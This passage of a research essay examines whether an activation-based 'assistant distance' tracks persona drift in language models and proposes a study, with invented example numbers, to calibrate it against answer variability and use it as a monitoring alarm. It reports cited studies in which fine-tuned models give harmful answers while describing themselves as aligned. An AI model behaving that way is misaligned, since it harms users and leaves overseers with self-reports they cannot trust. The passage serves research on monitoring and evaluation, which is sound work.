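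Where the projection and the rating were significantly related, the projection before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating, and the projection after it explained 13.6%. Asking the question typically moved the projection by 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply moved it as far, so any change of subject may have this effect.

Steering along a state's direction changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings had some connection with the activations. But a rating was most closely related to the direction for its own state in only 9 of the 32. The assistant distance is best measured before asking any question about the persona, because a reading taken during the answer may mostly reflect the question.

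Activations and behaviour can also change while the self-report stays the same. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes models in which an artificially added "pain" state altered behaviour and remained detectable when the model formed its answer. The models could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training they reported it no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

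### When two self-reports conflict

Whether activations and self-reports disagree can depend on which self-report researchers ask for. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 to be misaligned and then realigned them. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful while they were misaligned than before or after, so their self-reports changed with their behaviour.

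The pattern was less consistent in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI, and counted how many of 350 questions it answered harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
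|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

When choosing between two descriptions of themselves, the last three versions picked "aligned" every time. But they rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original model, so the ratings captured part of a change that the choice did not show at all.

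In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every version, including those whose self-reports matched their behaviour. So agreement between report and behaviour does not show that one internal state produces both. Every version also gave harmful answers to more questions over ten attempts than in one, so its harmful behaviour was inconsistent, which could not be seen from a self-description that the model chose in every run.

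### Behavioural tests for each disagreement

An unusual reading or an unusual self-report can have several causes, and each predicts something different about the model's choices.

| Reading and self-report | Possible explanation | Behavioural test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the assistant, strange report | Post-training taught the model to describe itself this way | Compare practical decisions with those of a model that describes itself normally | The decisions are the same |
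| Near the assistant, strange report | The persona changed in a way that the direction misses | Offer choices on which the claimed character and the assistant would differ | The model chooses as the claimed character would |
| Near the assistant, strange report | The question prompted the claim | Run the same tasks with and without the question | Behaviour changes only after the question |
| Far from the assistant, normal report | The model is writing in a requested style or about another character | In the same context, ask for plain decisions on other matters | The decisions match the default assistant's |
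| Far from the assistant, normal report | The persona changed, but the trained answer about identity survived | Give the model tasks that don't mention its identity | The decisions differ from the default's in a consistent way |
| Far from the assistant, normal report | The persona is unsettled | Repeat one decision with irrelevant changes to the context | The decisions vary more than the default's |

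There is some evidence for the first explanation. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) discusses an experiment in which 50 models answered 45 psychological questionnaires. The models differed most in how readily they described themselves as having feelings, mental images and inner speech. Versions of the same base model sometimes differed widely, which suggests that post-training shaped these descriptions. A claim to have feelings may therefore be part of a model's normal assistant persona.

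The closest real example of a model giving a strange self-report while its activations are near the assistant's is Qwen playing an information broker under activation capping. It behaved more like the assistant than like the broker, but capping had forced its activations into the assistant's range, so this doesn't show that activations measured without capping would be as reliable a guide to behaviour.

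When a model's activations are far from the assistant direction but its self-report is normal, it matters whether the model is playing a character or only representing one. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) makes this distinction for AI agents that lose their system-level persona instructions while the conversation still contains plenty of text in that persona's voice. A model summarising a pirate novel could also have pirate-like activations and still make every decision as the assistant.

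Researchers could record the activation reading first, then run the self-report and each behavioural task in separate copies of the conversation so that the tests don't affect each other.

Suppose a model's activations are far from the assistant direction, but the model says it is a normal assistant. Researchers make 100 copies of the conversation, add a different irrelevant remark to each, and ask whether a nurse should report a colleague's minor theft. The default assistant says yes in 95 of 100 copies. If this model says yes 94 times, the distance probably reflects style or subject matter. If it says yes 10 times, its persona has changed, but its answer is still fairly settled, with a disagreement score of 0.18. If it says yes 50 times, the score is 0.5, and its persona is as unsettled as possible on this question. The distance and the self-report could be the same in all three cases.

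## How could the distance be calibrated against behaviour?

None of the studies discussed so far compares a persona's assistant distance with how much its answers vary. The study proposed below would make that comparison, and the numbers in its worked examples are invented. Researchers would give one model many personas and measure each persona's distance on one set of questions. On a second set, they would measure how much each persona's answers change when nothing important has changed. They would then calibrate the distance by finding out how much variation to expect at each value.

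### Choose the personas and questions

Researchers could start with the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, because those models' activations can be read. The personas would be the default assistant and at least 100 of the original 275 roles, with descriptions of similar length and detail.

The questions should be ones that training left open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find such questions in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They randomly paired 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a punchy paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request, and a judge scored every answer on both values,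 from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value gave the larger deviation. Most of the models diverged on more than 70,000 requests.

Models from different companies may disagree because each company chose different behaviour, so disagreement among models that share a written specification is better evidence of a gap in the specification. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five failed on 5.1% of the requests on which they strongly disagreed, compared with 1.1% of random requests. Many of these cases involved conflicting or ambiguous principles.

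Researchers should not select questions by how much the tested personas vary on them, because that would build the result into the study. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in one of its analyses, where entropy helped to define the subset of questions on which entropy then behaved as predicted. Researchers can use other models to select the questions instead.

A few questions with settled answers would serve as a control. Ding and colleagues asked 22 models five factual questions, such as the capital of France, and a long coding session did not change the score for 21 of them. If a model gives varying answers even to a question like 7 times 8, it is probably malfunctioning.

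### Sample the answers

For each persona and question, researchers could sample ten answers for each combination of five wordings and five unrelated earlier exchanges, which gives 250 answers. With 100 personas and 40 questions, the total would be a million answers, slightly fewer than Lu and colleagues collected from each model in their harm experiment.

The wordings should vary every part of the prompt. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models under five personas. They wrote five equivalent versions of the persona description, the task instruction, the question and the symbols that label the options. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of questions, these changes together explained more of the variation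 in answers than the choice of persona did.

Repeating the training is the step that takes the most compute, but two studies of fine-tuning suggest that it matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending only on the random seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares three seeds and finds typical standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.076 in how far models agree with a political party.

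Three training runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation of scores across runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. With five runs, it is about 0.6 to 2.9 times. Researchers with a limited budget might therefore do better to train a small model many times than a large one twice.

### Score how much the answers vary

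When the model chooses between fixed options, choice entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. If the options occur with frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on, then

*H* = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The result is 0 bits if the answer never changes, 0.47 if one of two options occurs 90% of the time, and 1 if they are equally common. It ranks two-option questions in the same order as the disagreement score, but it has the advantage that it splits neatly into two parts:

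total entropy = average entropy within each context + entropy due to differences between contexts

The first part reflects random sampling and the second reflects susceptibility to context. For example, two personas might both say yes half the time:

| | Yes after context 1 | Yes after context 2 | Total entropy | Within contexts | Between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
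| Persona B | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Counting paraphrases as different answers would make a wordy persona look unsettled, as it would with the disagreement score. Small samples also make the entropy estimate too low on average, by about 0.07 bits for ten draws between two options, so every persona needs the same number of draws.

The answers being compared must also be to the same question. *THEATRON* (2026) has models with assigned personas make 102 decisions to buy, hold or sell a share. The entropy of those decisions had almost no correlation with how much a persona's returns differed between runs (ρ = 0.032, with a wide interval from −0.45 to 0.49). This makes sense, because an investor who always buys after a fall and sells after a rise behaves consistently, even though their decisions have high entropy over the whole sequence.

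For numerical answers, such as an amount of money, a variance decomposition does the same job. For one persona and one question,

Var(*y*) = σ²(wording) + σ²(context) + σ²(training run) + σ²(interactions) + σ²(random draw)

Each term is the variance from one source, and the interaction terms cover cases such as a context that matters only with one wording. None of these sources should matter, so the sum of the terms measures how underspecified the persona is on that question.

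Researchers should compare these variances in absolute terms, not as percentages. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute 92.3% of the variance in self-reports to the assigned persona and 6.8% to repeated runs, but their personas ranged from almost no ADHD symptoms to severe ones. With more similar personas, the same variance between runs would be a larger share of the total. The share also depends on what researchers score. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling accounts for 10.6% of the variance in originality but 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas.

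Averaging over questions gives each persona one score. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, uses a formula from generalizability theory to decide how much sampling an audit needs. A simple version for this study is

reliability = σ²(persona) / (σ²(persona) + σ²(error) / *n*)

where σ²(persona) is the variance in true scores between personas, σ²(error) is the error variance from using a single question, and *n* is the number of questions. If these variances are 0.02 and 0.2, then 15 questions give a reliability of 0.6 and 40 give 0.8.

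### Add behavioural tests that already exist

A single set of dilemmas might miss much of a persona's behaviour. Three published methods could supplement it, though none directly measures underspecification as a whole.

*ContextEcho*, the benchmark from Ding and colleagues, measures how susceptible a model is to a realistic context. Its 25 questions cover identity, experience, preferences, the model's relationship with the user, and its view of itself as a coder. In six models that drifted, a real coding session lowered the assistant-like score by 0.63 points for questions about the relationship but only 0.09 for questions about identity, so a study that asked only "Who are you?" would have missed most of the change.

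These scores partly measure tone, which the assistant direction also tracks, so *ContextEcho*'s checks that don't use a judge are especially useful. In one, the model must output a single terminal command with no introduction, and a simple program checks whether it did. Four Claude models broke this rule 18 to 53 percentage points more often after real sessions than after filler. Another counts features such as hedging phrases and line breaks.

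*ContextEcho* also shows why sample size matters. With five answers per condition, DeepSeek V3 appeared to become one point more assistant-like after the coding session, but with 125 it became 0.44 points less assistant-like. Some empty replies from the original provider had also contributed to the error.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used a revealed-preference method to measure which traits a model prefers to express. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. The model then answered a real user's message, and a judge inferred the trait from the answer. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, they calculated Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A trait that leads another by 400 points is chosen over it about 91% of the time.

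Maiya and colleagues used this method on three models before and after training them to be loving. The scores spread out, which means the preferences became stronger. The average rank correlation between the three models' preferences rose from 0.44 to 0.87. We would expect both changes if training had settled more of the character.

However, 25,000 choices among some 11,000 possible pairs is only about two per pair, too few to show whether a model chooses consistently. A model that is always formal about contracts and always playful about birthdays could also score equally on the two traits. The calibration study should therefore repeat the same pair with the same message.

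These trained models would be a demanding test of the proposal. A model trained to be sarcastic may be far from its original default along the original axis, even though training has covered its new character thoroughly. If its answers are consistent, then consistency depends on training coverage rather than on distance alone.

A third method captures how far training in one area determines behaviour in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed

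Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time should give unsafe DIY advice about 62% of the time.

This formula fitted well across models, with an R² of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results of a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. The predicted rates measure how common a trait is, not how consistently a model answers one question. But the formula is a strong baseline that the assistant distance would have to beat, and it needs no activations.

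The slope β also depended on which layers the researchers trained. For medical and DIY advice, it was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Researchers could therefore find two models that give equally unsafe medical advice but differ in how unsafe their DIY advice is, and test whether their distances also differ. Steered models would be a poor substitute, since steering at different layers did not reproduce this pattern.

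### Compare the variation with distance

For each persona, researchers would record the mean, spread and susceptibility of the distance. They could then fit

entropy = b₀ + b₁ × mean distance + b₂ × spread + b₃ × susceptibility + error

The proposal holds only if the mean distance predicts entropy. If only the spread or susceptibility predicts it, activations are still informative, but distance from the assistant direction is not the useful measure. Researchers should first fit the mean distance alone, because the three predictors may be closely correlated, and plot the results in case entropy peaks at intermediate distances.

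Measurement error will make any relationship look weaker. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for distance and 0.6 for entropy, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.37. Distance would then seem to explain 13% of the variance in entropy when it really explains 25%. Increasing the number of questions from 15 to 40 would raise entropy's reliability to 0.8 and the observed correlation to 0.42.

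The study would need about 55 roles to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37 at the 5% significance level. With all 275 roles, the 95% interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.47, or 0.36 to 0.64 after correcting for measurement error. Collecting more answers from the same few roles would narrow the interval much less.

### Rule out easier explanations

Researchers should fit the formula on some roles and test it on others. If they hold out only some of the responses from a role such as a pirate, the formula can succeed by recognising the pirate. They must also choose the layer using only the first group of roles. *Why2Speak* (2026), which predicts decisions from activations, takes this precaution because picking the best layer on the test data makes the results look too good.

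The Assistant Axis should predict entropy better than random directions do. Activations vary little along most random directions, so random mixtures of the role components would be a harder test. *Many Are My Names* compares the feature it studies with random directions that have the same cosine with an assistant direction. A similar comparison would be useful here, because if any direction with a cosine of 0.7 to the axis predicts entropy as well as the axis does, the exact axis doesn't matter.

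A predictor that sees only the text might predict behaviour as well as the distance does, since the user's latest message explained most of the variance in position in Lu and colleagues' experiments. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) provides a standard for this comparison. It gives its text and activation predictors the same stories, cut off at the same character, and counts activations as superior only if they significantly beat each of two text predictors.

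A stricter version keeps the same words but has the model read them instead of writing them. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) copies a whole conversation into a single user message and labels it as a transcript. If the distance predicts entropy just as well when the model only reads a pirate's reply, the distance reflects the pirate's prose rather than the state of a model playing the pirate.

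The model should answer the same questions in every role. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) did this for six occupations in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* They included questions from outside each occupation so that the lawyer direction, for example, would not simply represent the topic of law. Researchers should also compare pairs of prompts for the same role that differ in one small detail, and test whether the prompt farther from the assistant direction produces less settled answers.

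The result should hold whether the direction is extracted as the Assistant Axis, the first principal component or a persona vector, since these can give different readings. It should also hold at neighbouring layers. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* groups 22 personas by distance from the assistant and compares how they recognise their own writing. Its main trends keep the same sign at every layer from 0 to 60.

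Extracting a stable direction would not by itself calibrate the distance against behaviour. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that their role vectors for Llama 3.1 8B were reproducible and easy to tell apart. But injecting them raised the rate at which the model successfully expressed the role by at most 7.0 percentage points, compared with 22.8 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Test three kinds of validity

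Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe validating a psychological test by giving it to people, measuring the outcome of interest independently, and correlating that outcome with the test scores. The basic comparison between distance and behaviour works the same way. But no single outcome fully captures underspecification, so one correlation can't settle whether the distance measures it.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed comparing several traits, each measured in several ways. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. Theatrical style is the most obvious other trait here:

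| The assistant distance's correlation with | Trait | Method | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers | Same | Different | 0.37 |
| A judge's rating of theatrical style | Different | Different | 0.55 |
| Projection onto a direction for theatrical style | Different | Same | 0.70 |

The distance has some convergent validity in this example, because the correlation of 0.37 is above zero. It fails the test of discriminant validity, because that correlation should be the largest of the three and isn't. Such a distance would measure style better than it measures underspecification.

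Discriminant validity is usually harder to establish. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria to six personality traits in simulated users. Different methods of measuring the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average, and the correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. Only 68% also met both discriminant criteria.

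A measure has incremental validity if it improves on the predictions researchers could make without it. For the distance, the existing predictors would include the text, the judged style and the amount of pre-training text about the character. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends discriminant and incremental tests as the main check on measures built from text embeddings, which often pick up topic or style. Measures built from activations, such as the distance, carry the same risk.

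Adding style to a regression may not remove its influence, however. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that when a control variable is measured imperfectly, researchers will often conclude that another variable adds predictive information when it doesn't. Suppose distance and entropy are related only through true style, which has a correlation of 0.7 with distance and 0.6 with entropy. Distance and entropy will then have a correlation of 0.42. If the judge's style ratings have a reliability of 0.6, controlling for them lowers that correlation only to 0.23, which would be highly significant with 275 roles. Larger samples make the false result more convincing, so researchers need better style ratings or a model that accounts for their error.

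### Decide in advance what would count

Researchers should fix the criteria before collecting data, as Ding and colleagues did for their main analysis. The following would be reasonable:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entropy rises with distance in held-out roles, across models and extraction methods, and distance improves on text and style | Supports the metric |
| Separate training runs also disagree more about distant personas | Strong support, because the variation comes from training |
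| The correlation is near zero, both measures are reliable, and the plot shows no curve | Refutes the metric |
| The correlation disappears after properly controlling for text or style | Refutes it as a measure of underspecification |
| Random mixtures of role components predict entropy equally well | Refutes the claim that the assistant direction is special |
| The sign changes with the extraction method | Refutes it as a general metric |
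| Entropy peaks at intermediate distances | Refutes the simple proposal, but a curved calibration might work |
| The correlation is near zero and the entropy scores are unreliable | Inconclusive |

A well-measured null result would be informative. With 275 roles and the reliabilities above, an observed correlation of zero would put the true correlation between about −0.16 and 0.16.

### Check whether it would work as an alarm

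Even a metric that passed these tests could make a poor alarm. Suppose that a company flags any conversation in which the distance exceeds a threshold, and that 2% of conversations really drift into an unsettled persona. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of those conversations, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent in 90% of the others. In 10,000 conversations:

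- 200 drift, and the alarm catches 160 of them.
- 9,800 do not drift, and the alarm flags 980 of them anyway.

Only 160 of the 1,140 alarms are right, or 14%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of conversations that drift. Raising the specificity to 99% would make 62% of the alarms right. Using the original alarm only where drift is common would help even more: if 30% of therapy-like conversations drift, 77% of its alarms there would be right. A company would therefore need to know how often drift occurs in each kind of conversation before choosing a threshold, and would have to test that threshold on conversations that it had not used to set it.
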